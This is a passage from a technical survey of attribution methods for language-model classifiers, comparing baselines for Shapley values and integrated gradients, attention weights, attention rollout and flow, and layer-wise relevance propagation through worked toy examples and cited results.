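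The result for sampled words is surprising, since they produce the most natural texts. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange a text is to the model. If a language model fills the gaps in a positive review with "dull" and "boring", the classifier may correctly classify the new text as negative, and the test counts this as an error. The comparison is more convincing for the other substitutes, which aren't meant to add content.

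Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study a systematic form of the problem called missingness bias, in which removal pushes predictions toward a particular class. In their example, an image model detects a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas, although the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias as

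D_KL(class frequencies on reduced inputs ‖ class frequencies on full inputs)

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the model predicts each class equally often in both cases. A nonzero value doesn't always indicate a fault. If a comment is toxic because of one phrase, a good classifier should call more comments harmless once words are missing.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the model. They fit a linear function to its logits, Wz + b, so that the prediction on a reduced input matches the prediction on the full one. In tests that included Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions, this improved accuracy on reduced inputs, and on brain scans it also improved SHAP and LIME explanations. The correction takes little compute but needs access to the logits, and the scores describe the corrected model, not the original one.

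### Averaging over replacements

Instead of a fixed symbol, the value function can use the average output over many replacements. Let x_S be the tokens that stay and X_R the random tokens that fill the removed positions. There are two common ways to draw them:

- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], with X_R drawn independently of x_S
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S], with X_R drawn from texts that contain x_S

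Suppose that half the texts in a dataset are "Hong Kong" and half are "New York". A model outputs 1 if the first word is "Hong" and 0 if it is "New", and ignores the second word completely. For the text "Hong Kong", the two value functions are:

| Words left in | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hong | 1 | 1 |
| Kong | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hong, Kong | 1 | 1 |

With the marginal version, "Hong" gets a Shapley value of 0.5 and "Kong" gets 0. With the conditional version, both get 0.25. Since "Kong" only follows "Hong" in the data, every sample that keeps "Kong" also contains "Hong", so "Kong" receives half the credit for a word the model uses. Even if only 80% of the texts with "Kong" began with "Hong", and "Hong" still began half of all texts, "Kong" would score 0.15. The null player axiom doesn't prevent this, because "Kong" does change the conditional v.

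The marginal version has a different weakness. To find the value of "Kong" alone, it must run the model on "New Kong", which never occurs in the data. The toy model handles this text correctly by construction, but a real transformer would have to extrapolate.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) describes the same division in the literature. Some critics fault marginal sampling for ignoring how features depend on each other, while others fault conditional sampling for failing to separate correlated features that affect the model differently. The choice should depend on the question. Conditional sampling measures how informative a word is about the output, including through what it implies about other words. Marginal sampling is better for finding out which words the model itself uses, though its results depend on how well the model behaves on unnatural texts.

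Plausible replacements also affect the prediction themselves. Lu examined a BERT classifier that labelled the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. In one sample, where "brief" had replaced "confusing", changing "plot" to "practice" raised the probability of a negative label from 0.03 to 0.51. This comparison makes "plot" look strongly positive, although Lu's tests indicated that it was the second most important word for the negative label. The change came from adding "practice" as much as from removing "plot". Lu's remedy gives more weight to replacements that provide the model with little information about the label.

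### The baseline in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients never removes a token, but it needs a baseline as well. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of input entry i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where F is the model's output, x the input and x′ the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral averages the gradient along this line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the distance that entry i has travelled. For text, the entries are the numbers in the token embeddings, and a token's score is the sum over its entries. In practice the computer adds up gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line. The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), which is the counterpart of efficiency for Shapley values.

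Averaging gradients along the path from a baseline solves a problem with plain gradients, which can be zero even when the input has changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that equals x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, though the output has risen from 0 to 1. On the path from a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. With the same function and input but a baseline of 1, the whole path lies on the flat part and the score is 0.

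Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ even with the same baseline. For the function min(x₁, x₂), the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to x₁ because x₁ is always the smaller number along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5. With the baseline (0, 2), both methods assign the whole change to x₁.

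Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline input that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. They use a black picture for images and all-zero embeddings for text, though they acknowledge that the latter isn't a valid text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero naturally represents a word with no importance. They also worry that Shapley methods run the model on mixtures of input and baseline unlike anything in training. The same concern applies to their own method, since a point halfway along the path from baseline to input generally matches no real sequence of words. Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 7*, describe a variant that follows a curved path closer to real word embeddings.

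### When only the baseline changes

The planted-token experiment by Bastings and colleagues shows how much the baseline can matter when the model, text and method stay the same. They ran integrated gradients on BERT classifiers with three baselines. The table gives the share of planted tokens that ranked first when there was a single token, or in the top two when the order of a pair determined the label.

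| Planted tokens and data | Zero embedding | Mask | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, short film reviews | 29% | 71% | 79% |
| One, long film reviews | 59% | 99% | 28% |
| One, online comments | 41% | 69% | 36% |
| Pair, short film reviews | 31% | 71% | 14% |
| Pair, long film reviews | 50% | 61% | 27% |
| Pair, online comments | 47% | 47% | 18% |

Padding was the best baseline for a single token in short reviews and the worst in every other row, so a developer who tested only that easiest case would have made a poor choice for the others. The effect of the baseline also depends on the model. On the older recurrent network, all the baselines found a single token at least 99% of the time.

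LIME removes tokens entirely, and Bastings and colleagues varied only the symbol that replaced them. In short reviews where a planted token determined the label only if a second one was also present, LIME found 88% of these tokens with the unknown-word symbol and 62% with the mask. Most other differences between the symbols were much smaller. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word symbol did better because it appeared in the classifiers' training on the task, whereas the mask appeared only in BERT's earlier general training. Deleting tokens without replacing them gave worse results on average than using either symbol.

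These results favour the mask for integrated gradients, but *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) recommends the zero embedding overall. In one of its tests, zero, mask, padding and average embeddings performed about equally well. In another, the mask was best, zero was close behind, and padding and average embeddings were worst. A baseline that works for one model and task therefore needs testing again for another.

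### Choosing and reporting a baseline

For ordinary classifiers, Hase and colleagues recommend blocked attention or the mask symbol. Blocking attention requires no neutral symbol and keeps every token in its place. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues use it for models that process images and text. It still isn't neutral, because it leaves more attention for the other tokens, which is why "film" received +1.26 in the toy classifier.

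The mask symbol is harder to justify for models that learn only to predict the next token, because their training usually doesn't include it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still uses it with large language models and claims that it avoids out-of-distribution artifacts. That is plausible only if the model was trained with masks, as the Guide Labs model of Madsen and colleagues was.

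Replacing a token with a realistic alternative makes its score an explicit comparison between the two. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), a paper on a software library, advises choosing baselines that fit the context. Its example replaces "Dave" with "Sarah", "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" and "lawyer" with "doctor" in a sentence about a person's interests. The score of "lawyer" then measures the effect of Dave being a lawyer rather than a doctor, not the effect of leaving out his profession.

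*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) uses a neutral sentence as the baseline for FinBERT, a model that rates the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1. A statement about strong earnings scored 0.94, and the baseline, which mentioned only a "financial statement", scored −0.04. "Strong" received 0.95 of the difference and "earnings" only 0.05. But "earnings" was compared with "financial statement", which is just as neutral. If the baseline had said "losses", "earnings" would probably have scored much higher.

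Captum also accepts several baselines at once. Because Shapley values are linear, averaging the scores from several baselines gives the same result as averaging the value functions first. For "Hong Kong", the baseline "New York" gives scores of 1 and 0, and the baseline "Hong Kong" gives 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5 and 0, which is the marginal result. Separate scores are more informative because the average hides how far the baselines disagree. In the toy classifier, "not" has the lowest score under all three baselines, but the order of "good" and "film" depends on the baseline, so a developer could rely only on the first finding.

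Bau Lab advises researchers to report and justify their baseline. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that test results depend on whether tokens are masked or replaced, and recommends comparing methods using identical changes to the text.

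## Attention weights as a measure of relevance

Attention weights need no baseline and no extra runs of the model. Each token has one, and the weights are positive and sum to 1, so they look like relevance scores. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, trace this interpretation to machine translation. Bahdanau and colleagues, who introduced attention there, plotted the weights between the source words and each word their model generated, and these weights often linked words that were translations of each other.

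In the three-token classifier, however, they would put "film" first, although it adds nothing to the sum.

### What the weights leave out

A token's contribution to an attention head depends on its value as well as its attention weight. If the value of "not" were +8 instead of −8, the classifier's output would be +2.8 instead of −2, but every weight would stay the same. Since weights are never negative, they can't show whether a word counts for or against the film.

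In a model with several layers, the later weights apply to positions whose hidden states already mix several words. Suppose a two-layer model reads "not good", lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, and makes its prediction from the position of "good". In the first layer, this position gives 0.8 of its attention to "not" and 0.2 to itself. In the second layer, it gives 0.1 to the position of "not" and 0.9 to itself. The second layer's weights make "good" look nine times as important as "not", but most of the hidden state at the position of "good" came from "not" in the first layer. Combining the weights from both layers gives "not" 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 of the attention and "good" only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

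That calculation leaves out the residual connections. If they contribute as much as attention does, half of the content at each position bypasses attention in every layer, and the shares become 0.43 for "not" and 0.57 for "good". In a real model, the proportion depends on the sizes of the vectors, which attention weights don't measure.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) shows that attention heads often concentrate on different parts of a text. To get one score per token, people usually take the average or the maximum over the heads. Suppose three heads give "film" weights of 0.9, 0 and 0, and "not" weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5. "Not" has the higher average (0.37 against 0.30), but "film" has the higher maximum. Neither rule accounts for how much the rest of the model uses each head, though some methods learn a weight for each one.

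### The dispute over recurrent classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions in text classification, question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their main models were bidirectional recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

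They ranked the tokens of each text by attention, gradient and leave-one-out, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of tokens in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. The table shows the average τ between attention and each of the other two measures, given as a range where the average differed by predicted class.

| Data | Gradient, recurrent network | Leave-one-out, recurrent network | Gradient, word-by-word network |
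|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Long film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital records, type of anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Attention weights agree with the gradients much better in the word-by-word network, which processes each word separately before the attention layer, than in the recurrent network. Jain and Wallace therefore suspect that agreement is weaker in the recurrent network because any word in the text may have influenced each of its hidden states. Gradients and leave-one-out usually agree with each other better than attention agrees with either, by more than 0.2 on average.

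For the second test, they left the hidden states unchanged and shuffled the weights among the positions 100 times for each text. The output often barely changed, even when one token had originally held a large weight. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between the weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to this maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones "was", but with both sets the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive.

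Hospital records of patients whom the model classed as diabetic were an exception. Changing the attention weights for these records changed the output considerably, probably because a few words in a record are enough to identify diabetes.

In independent work, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that the weights correctly rank the hidden states entering the attention layer, whichever words those states came from (*Is Attention Interpretable?*). To remove an item, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others, as in the toy classifier. Removing the item with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in models that attend to whole sentences in their last attention layer, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset.

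They then removed items one after another until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They also ranked the items by the gradient of the model's confidence with respect to each attention weight. In every model that combined information from different words before the attention layer, texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

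The toy classifier shows how this can happen. Removing tokens in order of attention weight takes out "film" first, which lowers the output from −2 to −4, and then "not", which leaves "good" alone at +2. Only the second removal changes the class. The gradient of the output with respect to a token's weight is the token's value, so ranking tokens by gradient for the unfavourable class puts "not" first. Removing that word alone raises the output to 0.57 and changes the class.

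When the models did not mix words before the attention layer, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. Models that mixed only neighbouring words needed fewer removals than recurrent ones. Both results fit Jain and Wallace's explanation, but mixing isn't the only reason the attention order can fail. In the toy classifier, it fails without any mixing because the values differ.

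### The reply and the question of alternatives

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. Training adjusts the part of a network that computes attention together with the other parts, so weights that a researcher sets by hand, separately for each text, may be ones that no trained model would produce. It is also unsurprising that altered weights can give the same output, because long film reviews in the data average 179 tokens, and 179 numbers can be combined into a single output in many ways. They added that an attention map can be an explanation without being the only one.

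For a fairer test, they trained a complete adversarial model to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different tokens. For each text, its training minimized

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷ and α are the predictions and attention weights of the adversary a and the original model b. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets how strongly the training rewards different weights. One adversary for long film reviews slightly exceeded the original's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 (0.906 against 0.902), with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41. On short reviews, another reached a divergence of 0.51 with an F1 score only 0.008 lower. So different weights can accompany nearly the same predictions even in a properly trained model, but Wiegreffe and Pinter showed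 that the earlier experiment had exaggerated how freely the weights can vary.

"Attention is not not Explanation" replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrained the models. The F1 score for telling world news from business news fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, while the score for diabetes fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The paper concluded that the news data can't settle whether attention explains a model's predictions, because the model doesn't need attention to classify the news.

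Another test used the attention weights of a recurrent network in a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help the simpler network. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Weights the simpler network uses | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
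| From the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights helped the simpler network more than the weights it learned by itself. This is good evidence that attention picks out words that are useful for the task, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, meaning that the weights reflect how the recurrent network itself used those words in a particular text. The adversary's results also need caution because it is a different model, so its weights could describe its own computation correctly even where they differ from the original's.

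Bastings and Filippova cite an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that a causal explanation requires being able to change the cause while holding everything else constant. If this is impossible for attention in a deep network, as defenders of attention have objected, then attention cannot be a causal explanation.

Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone would use attention to measure relevance. They observed that the goal of most papers in the dispute was to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, usually for a developer. Saliency methods, their term for gradients, LRP and token removal, are designed to do that. These methods typically follow the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, whereas attention weights describe one intermediate point, where each word's representation may already include information from other words. Attention also saves little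 computation or effort, since gradients need only one additional backward pass and a line of code.

This argument is persuasive about the limits of attention, but it gives developers no basis for choosing a saliency method, and Bastings and Filippova deliberately endorse none. In the later planted-token experiment on BERT, even two gradient-based scores differed greatly in how often they identified the deciding token. Low agreement with gradients is therefore limited evidence against attention, and Jain and Wallace had warned that the measures they compared with attention were not ground truth.

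The dispute was also mostly about recurrent text classifiers, for which attention may matter little. Bastings and Filippova report that making the attention weights equal greatly worsens a translation model, while even random weights barely affect text classification. They still think it is worth studying what attention heads do, as long as nobody treats the results as a measure of each word's relevance.

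### Testing the direction of the effect

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether scores have the right sign. Its test removes the token with the largest absolute score and records the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction. If the score is positive but confidence rises, the score wrongly marks a word that lowered confidence as support for the prediction. The paper counts this as a violation, along with the reverse error for negative scores. It averages the results over deletion, blocked attention and the mask symbol to reduce the influence of any single baseline.

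The toy classifier fails this test. Its largest weight is on "film", but removing "film" changes the output from −2 to −4, which is a stronger prediction that the review is unfavourable.

Liu and colleagues also multiplied each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, or by only the size or the sign of that gradient. These are the shares of violations:

| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
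|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

In the toy classifier, weight times gradient equals weight times value, so "not" has the largest score, and its sign is correct.

Scores based on the size of the gradient are also never negative, yet they produce far fewer violations than the weights alone, so their top token must differ from that of the weights in many texts. The weights therefore do worse partly because they lack a sign and partly because the largest weight is often on the wrong token.

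Attention weights can mislead readers even if they were only meant to rank tokens by importance. A defender of attention could argue that a word that strongly opposes the prediction then deserves a high rank, so a violation is not an error. But people who see a highlighted word will usually take it as a reason for the prediction. In one negative review that Liu and colleagues show, "good service" appears alongside "horrible garbage", and attention can only mark both phrases in the same way.

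Standard faithfulness tests mostly missed these violations because they remove many tokens together, which hides an error at the top of the ranking. Almost every method also produced more violations in models with more layers.

### One layer written out

Experiments can show that two methods disagree without showing why. Lopardo and colleagues therefore studied a model simple enough for them to derive the scores as formulas. It has one attention layer with several heads and a linear output, but no residual connections or other nonlinear parts. For a single head, token t gets these scores:

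| Method | Score of token t |
|---|---|
| Attention | αₜ |
| Gradient | αₜ [ Wᵥᵀwᵀ + w(vₜ − v̄) Wₖᵀq / √d ] |
| LIME | approximately (3/2) w(αₜvₜ − α′ₜv′ₜ) |

αₜ and vₜ are the token's attention weight and value, v̄ is the weighted average of all the values, and w is the output layer, which turns the head's result into a single number. Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that produce values and keys, q is the query of the classification token, and d is the length of a key. In the LIME formula, v′ₜ is the value of the unknown-word symbol at the same position, and α′ₜ is the attention it would receive in a text containing only that symbol.

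All three scores contain αₜ, which explains why they often correlate, but only the gradient and LIME include the output layer. If wvₜ is zero, as for "film" in the toy classifier, the token's own term in the LIME formula is zero no matter how much attention the token receives. LIME's score also depends on the symbol that replaces the word, and it is close to zero when the symbol would contribute about as much as the word did.

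A small change to a token's embedding changes the token's value and how much attention it attracts, and the two parts of the gradient measure these effects in that order. The size of the second effect depends on αₜw(vₜ − v̄). In the toy classifier this is 0.3(−8 + 2) = −1.8 for "not", 0.2(2 + 2) = +0.8 for "good" and 0.5(0 + 2) = +1.0 for "film". More attention to "film" would raise the output because its value of 0 is higher than the average of −2. These three numbers are also the Shapley values with a placeholder of −2, since both calculations compare each token's value with −2.

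The gradient has one entry for each number in the embedding, so a user has to reduce it to a single score. Averaging the entries or taking the gradient's dot product with the embedding gives a score that can be positive or negative, while the usual measures of the gradient's length are never negative.

In a sentiment example from the paper, all the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only attention ranked "popular" highest, whether Lopardo and colleagues averaged the heads or took the maximum. They conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than attention weights. The formulas show this for their model, since the weights omit quantities that affect the output. The derivation for LIME assumes long texts without repeated words, although its result closely matched actual LIME scores on a 99-token review. Neither formula applies directly to a transformer with many layers.

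### Following attention through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two methods for combining the weights of all layers in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Both treat the model as a network of links. Every position in every layer is a node, and each attention weight belongs to a link between a position and one in the layer below. To represent the residual connections, both methods add an identity matrix I to the attention matrix A of each layer l and rescale the rows to sum to 1:

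Âₗ = (Aₗ + I) / 2

A user can apply this to one head at a time or to the average of the heads.

Attention rollout multiplies the resulting matrices from the last layer, L, down to the first:

R = Â_L … Â₂Â₁

The entry in row i and column j is the share of final position i that rollout traces to token j. For the position of "good" in the two-layer model that reads "not good", halving the attention weights and adding the residual links gives weights of 0.4 on "not" and 0.6 on "good" in the first layer, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Rollout then gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43 for "not" and 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 for "good", as calculated earlier. The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) notes that rollout is based on the assumption that token identities combine linearly from layer to layer.

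Attention flow treats the links as pipes whose capacities are the adjusted weights. An algorithm then finds the largest flow from a final position to a given token. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) states formally that no link may carry more than its capacity, and that the flow into each node between the source and the destination must equal the flow out.

A path in attention flow can carry as much as its narrowest link, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. In the same example, "not" gets a total of 0.45. Of this, 0.05 flows through the position of "not" and 0.4 through the position of "good", where the upper link could carry 0.95 but the lower one only 0.4. "Good" gets 0.6, again because of its lower link.

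According to *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Abnar and Zuidema found that attention flow agreed better with gradient scores than raw attention did and showed more distinct patterns in the higher layers. Attention flow is much slower than rollout, because its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens rather than the square.

Rollout and flow account for mixing and, roughly, for residual connections. But they don't use the values or the output layer, and averaging the heads still weights them all equally. In the three-token classifier, which has a single layer, both methods still rank "film" first.

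### Flows as Shapley values

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argue that attention flow has the theoretical basis that other attention scores lack. In their game, the players are the tokens of one layer, and the payoff of a coalition is the total flow through its members. They compute the flow only once, on the complete network, so removing a player subtracts that player's flow and leaves the rest unchanged. Each player's marginal contribution is therefore the same in every coalition, and its average over all joining orders, which is the Shapley value, equals the flow through that token.

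The players must come from a single layer, because blocking a position in one layer would change the flow through positions in others. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argued that raw attention weights, rollout scores and leave-one-out scores are not Shapley values except in special cases.

*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) identifies an error in the argument for flows. A network has only one largest total flow, but there may be several ways to route it. In the "not good" example, suppose the flow starts at the final position of "good" and may end at either word. The largest total is 1, of which 0.05 passes through the position of "not" and 0.95 through the position of "good". From the position of "good", the links to "not" and "good" can carry 0.4 and 0.6, which is 0.05 more than arrives. The algorithm can leave the spare 0.05 on either link, so "not" may receive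 anything from 0.40 to 0.45, and "good" receives the rest.

A game has only one set of Shapley values, so scores that depend on an arbitrary choice of route can't be Shapley values. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found this dependence in practice when they built the same network in two ways, with the links pointing in opposite directions. The total flow was the same, but the token scores differed for every sentence they tried.

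Computing the flow to each token separately, as in the previous example, avoids the ambiguity because each token's maximum flow has a unique value. But the scores in that example, 0.45 and 0.60, sum to 1.05 rather than to the total flow of 1, so they violate efficiency and can't be the Shapley values of this game either.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht repaired the method by adding a term that makes the solution unique. Their algorithm minimizes

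cᵀf − μ Σₑ [ log fₑ + log(uₑ − fₑ) ]

where fₑ is the flow on link e, uₑ is the link's capacity, and cᵀf becomes smaller as the total flow grows. The logarithms penalize flows close to zero or to a link's capacity, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes the function strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum. For a very small μ, the algorithm would divide the spare capacity in the example almost equally, with about 0.425 for "not" and 0.575 for "good". Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values.

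The repaired result is correct but reveals little about the model, because the payoff only adds up numbers that the algorithm has already fixed. Any list of numbers is the Shapley value of the game that adds them up, so the toy classifier's weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 would be Shapley values too. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky rejected raw attention weights as Shapley values because they assumed that an absent token's attention goes to the other tokens, but they didn't make the same adjustment for flows.

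Attention flow scores add up to the total flow, whereas SHAP scores must add up to a change in the model's output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the total flow doesn't reflect whether the prediction is correct, though they take it as a sign of the model's confidence.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also tried other capacities. In one version, they multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and averaged the results over the heads. They then masked the highest-ranked tokens in steps from 10% to 90% and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. On long film reviews, the probability fell by 0.31 with the repaired flow on plain attention weights, 0.33 with raw attention, 0.35 with rollout and 0.50 with the flow that used gradients. On the other four datasets, the repaired flow on plain attention weights did better than raw attention,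 and the version with gradients did better still. Adding gradients, which depend on the output, thus improved the ranking on all five datasets, whereas making the flow unique was not enough to beat raw attention on every one.

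## Tracing an output back through the network's layers

Even when attention methods combine attention weights across all layers, they leave out the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the output layer, all of which gradients include.

### Gradient times input

A gradient is only a rate of change. Gradient times input turns it into an amount by multiplying each entry of a token's embedding by the logit's gradient with respect to that entry and adding up the products:

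Rₜ = Σₖ xₜₖ · ∂(logit)/∂xₜₖ

Here xₜₖ is entry k of the embedding of token t. The score estimates how far the logit would fall if the embedding shrank to zero and the logit's rate of change stayed constant.

If each input's score is its value times its gradient, the scores for a linear function without a constant term add up to the output. For example, if the output is 3a − 2b, with a = 2 and b = 1, the scores are 6 and −2, which sum to 4. But if the output is the product x₁x₂x₃ and the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, the gradient for each input is the product of the other two, so every input scores 24. Each score correctly measures the effect of setting that input to zero, which removes the whole output of 24. However, the three scores sum to 72, so they can't be shares of the output.

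Transformers multiply attention weights by values in every layer, and gradient times input often does poorly on these models, as it did in the planted-token experiment on BERT.

### Conserving relevance from layer to layer

In 2015, Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides up the logit itself, for image classifiers. Other researchers later adapted it to transformers. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, state its conservation rule as

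Σₜ Rₜ⁰ = Σₜ Rₜ¹ = … = Σₜ Rₜᴸ = logit

where Rₜˡ is the relevance of position t in layer l, and layer 0 holds the token embeddings.

In a linear layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called a bias, zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ. LRP shares out the relevance of an output in proportion to what each input contributed to that sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ

The small number ε keeps the denominator away from zero. Suppose that a layer has inputs a = 2 and b = 1 and two outputs, p = 3a − 2b and q = a + 2b. Both outputs equal 4, and later layers have given p a relevance of 2 and q a relevance of 1. With ε = 0, the inputs get these shares:

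| Input | From p | From q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (6/4) × 2 = 3 | (2/4) × 1 = 0.5 | 3.5 |
| b | (−2/4) × 2 = −1 | (2/4) × 1 = 0.5 | −0.5 |

The totals sum to 3, the relevance that came in. If p also had a bias of 1, its value would be 5, and a fifth of its relevance would go to the bias instead of the tokens. Token scores therefore sum exactly to the logit only in a model without biases. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero to check whether an LRP program is correct.

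When large contributions nearly cancel, the inputs receive very large relevance scores of opposite sign. If two inputs contribute 6 and −5.9, the output is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 is split into 60 for the first and −59 for the second. A larger ε shrinks these scores but absorbs some of the relevance.

### Operations that need their own rules

The linear rule covers much of a transformer, including residual connections, which are sums. An activation function in a feed-forward network takes one number and returns one, so LRP passes its relevance back unchanged. Three other operations are harder to handle.

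In the three-token classifier, "not" contributes 0.3 × (−8) = −2.4. This product does not determine how much of the −2.4 is due to the attention weight and how much to the value.

The softmax computes each attention weight from all the raw scores. It also returns positive weights when every raw score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from any input.

Normalization rescales hidden states to keep their numbers in a stable range. The usual version subtracts the mean of a state's entries from each entry, divides the results by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned adjustment. Before that adjustment, the entries 1 and 3 become −1 and 1, and so do 2 and 6. Since scaling the state doesn't change the output, gradient times input assigns a total relevance of zero even when the output isn't zero. LRP solves this by treating the standard deviation as a constant. For the entries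 1 and 3, that constant is 1, so the second output is (x₂ − x₁)/2 and the entries get relevances of −0.5 and 1.5, which sum to the output of 1.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) recasts LRP as a game between two players moving backward through a network. It attributes the failure of conservation in transformers to normalization and the softmax. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle the softmax.

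### Holding the attention pattern fixed

In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed treating the attention weights as constants too. Attention then becomes an ordinary weighted sum, so the linear rule applies and all the relevance goes to the values. In the toy classifier, each token's relevance is its weight times its value.

| Method | not | good | film | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | What share of the attention does the token get? |
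| Fixed-attention LRP | −2.4 | +0.4 | 0 | What did the token add to the sum, given this attention pattern? |
| Leave-one-out | −2.57 | +1 | +2 | How much lower would the output be without this token? |
| Shapley value | −5.02 | +1.76 | +1.26 | What does the token add on average, over all joining orders? |

A developer needs leave-one-out to find out what would happen without "film", because the LRP score of 0 wrongly suggests that nothing would change. LRP is the right method for finding which words produced the negative number in this output.

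Treating attention weights as fixed also ignores why a word received its weight. Suppose a model answers a question about the colour of a car, and the word "colour" raises the attention on "red" without adding much content of its own. Fixed-attention LRP then assigns relevance to "red" and almost none to "colour".

### Tracing through the softmax

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, sends relevance through the attention weights as well. It divides the relevance of every product equally between the two factors. At the softmax it applies gradient times input, which gives raw score sᵢ the relevance

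R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · [ R(αᵢ) − αᵢ Σⱼ R(αⱼ) ]

where αᵢ is the attention weight that belongs to sᵢ. A raw score is itself the product of a query and a key, so AttnLRP splits its relevance again and continues to the hidden states they came from.

Raw scores of 1.10, 0.69 and 1.61 would produce the toy classifier's weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If all the relevance of a raw score went to its own token, AttnLRP's rules would give these results:

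| Token | Through the value | Through the raw score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1.2 | −0.99 | −2.19 |
| good | +0.2 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| film | 0 | +0.80 | +0.80 |

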